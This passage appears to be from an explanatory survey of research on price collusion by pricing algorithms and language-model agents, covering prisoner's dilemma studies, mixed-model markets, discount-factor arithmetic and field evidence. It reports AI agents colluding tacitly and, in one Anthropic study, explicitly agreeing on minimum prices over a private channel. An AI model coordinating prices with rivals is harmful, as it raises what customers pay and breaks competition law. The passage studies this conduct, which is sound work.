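In another test, Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without saying how. The average price set by two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04, just above cost, although the payoffs and the stated δ did not change.

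### Payoffs and partners in the prisoner's dilemma

Newer language models often respond to a stated δ, unlike the older one that Kasberger and colleagues tested. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents could give up some of their own payoff to benefit another agent, and they gossiped about how others had behaved. Most models cooperated more as δ rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.99, and this pattern was clearest in reasoning models.

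Models also change how much they cooperate when every payoff is multiplied by the same positive number, even though this leaves the grim-trigger threshold unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five commercial models at ten payoff scales and in five languages. The effect of scale was substantial, often went in opposite directions for different models, and depended on the language of the prompt.

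Some models cooperate even when partners change every round, so that a defector's victim cannot punish it in the next one. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated 56 percent of the time with fixed partners and 29 percent with changing ones. Among the models, Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 percent, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 percent.

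*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with six recent models, all of which defected every time when they played the game only once. Repeating the game produced some cooperation, but cooperation fell drastically when co-players varied. These models behave more as the theory assumes, at least in the one-shot game.

### Markets that mix models from different companies

Competing firms may well buy software built on different models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this case with the cheapest models from four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each market had four sellers and the same demand as in the previous experiments. The sellers could not communicate and were prompted to seek long-run profit over an unknown number of rounds. For each combination listed below, Lee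 ran 20 markets of 200 periods and measured the last 50 periods. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Models in the market | Profit gain | Average price | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
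| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The payoffs are identical in all eleven markets, and the threshold discount factor for sustaining the monopoly price is 0.56. Attributing the results to differences in the models' implicit discount factors would only restate the results unless those factors were measured separately. In 14 of the GPT sellers' 20 runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing, so the sellers' low profits do not indicate competition.

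Opening prices explain part of the pattern. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Both then cut their prices for about 30 periods and mostly stopped adjusting. But in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. A seller using grim trigger to maximise profit would have no reason to choose that price. These runs look more like the lock-in that Chica and colleagues described for Q-learners.

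Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average profit gain was 31 percent in mixed markets and 40 percent in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets with two Gemini sellers tended to be more collusive than the average of the corresponding single-model markets, while those pairing Claude with DeepSeek or GPT tended to be less collusive. Only the market with one seller of each model was clearly less collusive than average, and even that result depends on the choice of statistical test.

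The sellers that kept prices high did not earn the most. In the market shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the DeepSeek agents charged six cents less on average than the Gemini agents and earned considerably more. After period 30, when a rival had newly undercut it, a Gemini agent cut its price only 22 percent of the time and a Claude agent did so 18 percent of the time. Such infrequent retaliation suggests that the high prices do not depend on the threat of punishment. However, Lee counted any undercut of a cent or more and did not force large undercuts, which might have drawn a stronger response.

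### How firms connect the model to the market

The same language model can also price very differently depending on what it sees and how often it acts. Bichler and colleagues found that, with identical goods, agents kept prices high when they set a price every period and saw the full history of their rival's prices. Pairs of agents moved towards the competitive price when they instead saw summaries of their own past profits and, every 25 periods, chose probabilities that the program used to draw their prices.

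A seller that cannot see its rival's prices has trouble punishing an undercut, so the result is consistent with threats playing a role. But the two designs differ in several ways at once. Bichler and colleagues conclude that inspecting a firm's prompt and model is not enough to predict its prices.

Whether agents can message each other privately also matters. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents with the same costs, each aiming to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents colluded explicitly, agreeing on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

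Anthropic also counts the second case as collusion. Matching prices alone don't prove it, since competing sellers of identical goods also tend to charge the same price. The account includes neither the profits nor the time horizon needed to calculate a threshold. It also mentions a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could communicate. They all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards.

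### Which discount factor does a pricing program have?

Applying the condition to a real market requires a value of δ, and the interest rate gives one answer. For a firm that reprices daily and faces an interest rate of 5 percent a year,

δ = 1.05^(−1/365) ≈ 0.9999.

The condition then fails only if R − P is less than about 1/7,500 of T − P. For n identical sellers of identical goods, the threshold is 1 − 1/n, so about 7,000 sellers could sustain the monopoly price. Almost every market meets the condition at this δ, so the condition cannot help a regulator decide which markets to worry about.

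Other risks lower δ. A 1 percent chance each day that the product or the rival disappears reduces it to about 0.99, which is still high enough for nearly 100 sellers to collude. The length of a period also depends on how quickly rivals react. If they take 30 days to notice an undercut, the relevant δ at 5 percent interest is 0.996. The difficulty of detecting undercuts at all is a more serious obstacle.

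The δ inside a learning algorithm is a different quantity, which the designer chooses, often because it makes learning work well. A Q-learner that reprices daily with a δ of 0.95 gives profit a year away less than a hundred-millionth of the weight it gives today's profit. At 5 percent annual interest, its owner would give that future profit about 95 percent of the weight of today's.

Language models add a third possibility, the δ stated in the prompt. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining, distinguishes the patience a prompt assigns to an agent from the owner's patience over real time. The distinction also applies to pricing. An algorithm's own δ affects which prices it learns to charge, while its owner's δ determines whether the owner would gain by replacing it with one that undercuts. Both agents in a market could meet the grim-trigger condition while their owners do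 not, or the reverse.

### Petrol stations and online repricers

Commercial pricing software is common, and Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the firms that have adopted generative AI for pricing. The best-known field evidence predates these tools and comes from a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024). According to Lee's summary, margins in local markets with two stations rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

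We would expect this pattern if the programs learned to respond to each other, but also if their errors moved together or if the software was designed from the start to avoid price wars. The grim-trigger condition cannot distinguish between these explanations. Stations that reprice at least daily have a δ of about 0.9999 or higher by the interest-rate calculation, so they would almost certainly have met the condition before they adopted the software. A direct test would need estimates of T, R and P for each local market, along with differences in patience or speed of response. The study instead compares stations by whether they use the software.

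It is also uncertain how many sellers use programs that learn. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Calzolari and Hanspach (2025) in which 27 percent of companies that supply repricing software to online sellers said their algorithms were self-learning. This is a share of suppliers, not of sellers or sales. A supplier could also call its software self-learning because it forecasts demand, which would not make it like the agents in the simulations.

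### Letting people decide whether to delegate

Normann and colleagues studied what happens when people can choose whether to use a collusive algorithm. Their 300 participants played in pairs, each as a firm selling identical goods at whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers bought from the cheaper firm if its price was 4 or less. Participants played five repeated games, each with a 95 percent chance of continuing after every round.

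One group set prices without help. In a second group, participants could hand over all pricing to an algorithm at the start of each game. In a third, the algorithm recommended prices, which participants could override. The algorithm was a frozen Q-learner that had learned a win-stay, lose-shift strategy. It charged 4 if both firms had charged 4 in the last round, punished an undercut by charging 1, and returned to 4 once both firms had charged 1.

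At δ = 0.95, these payoffs easily satisfy the theory's condition for collusion. Each firm earns 120 a round when both charge 4, while a firm that undercuts at 3 earns 180 once. The minimum δ that sustains collusion is 1/3 for grim trigger with a punishment price of zero, and 2/3 for the algorithm's milder punishment. A player who undercuts the algorithm and then accepts one round of punishment earns 180 + 0.95 × 30, or about 209, compared with 234 for charging 4 in both rounds.

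Adoption of the algorithm ranged from 45 to 86 percent across games and groups. It was higher when participants could override the algorithm, and it declined with experience. In the first game, prices were highest in the group that could delegate completely. By the last game, prices in both groups with access to the algorithm were significantly lower than in the group without it. Normann and colleagues attribute the lower prices to participants who overrode the algorithm's recommendations or undercut its prices, which discouraged others from using it.

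The continuation probability was the same in all three groups, so the experiment does not test how δ affects prices. The grim-trigger condition held by a wide margin throughout, so it cannot explain why access to a collusive algorithm ended up lowering prices. An algorithm's threat can make undercutting unprofitable, but people may still undercut if they do not understand the threat or want to see what happens.
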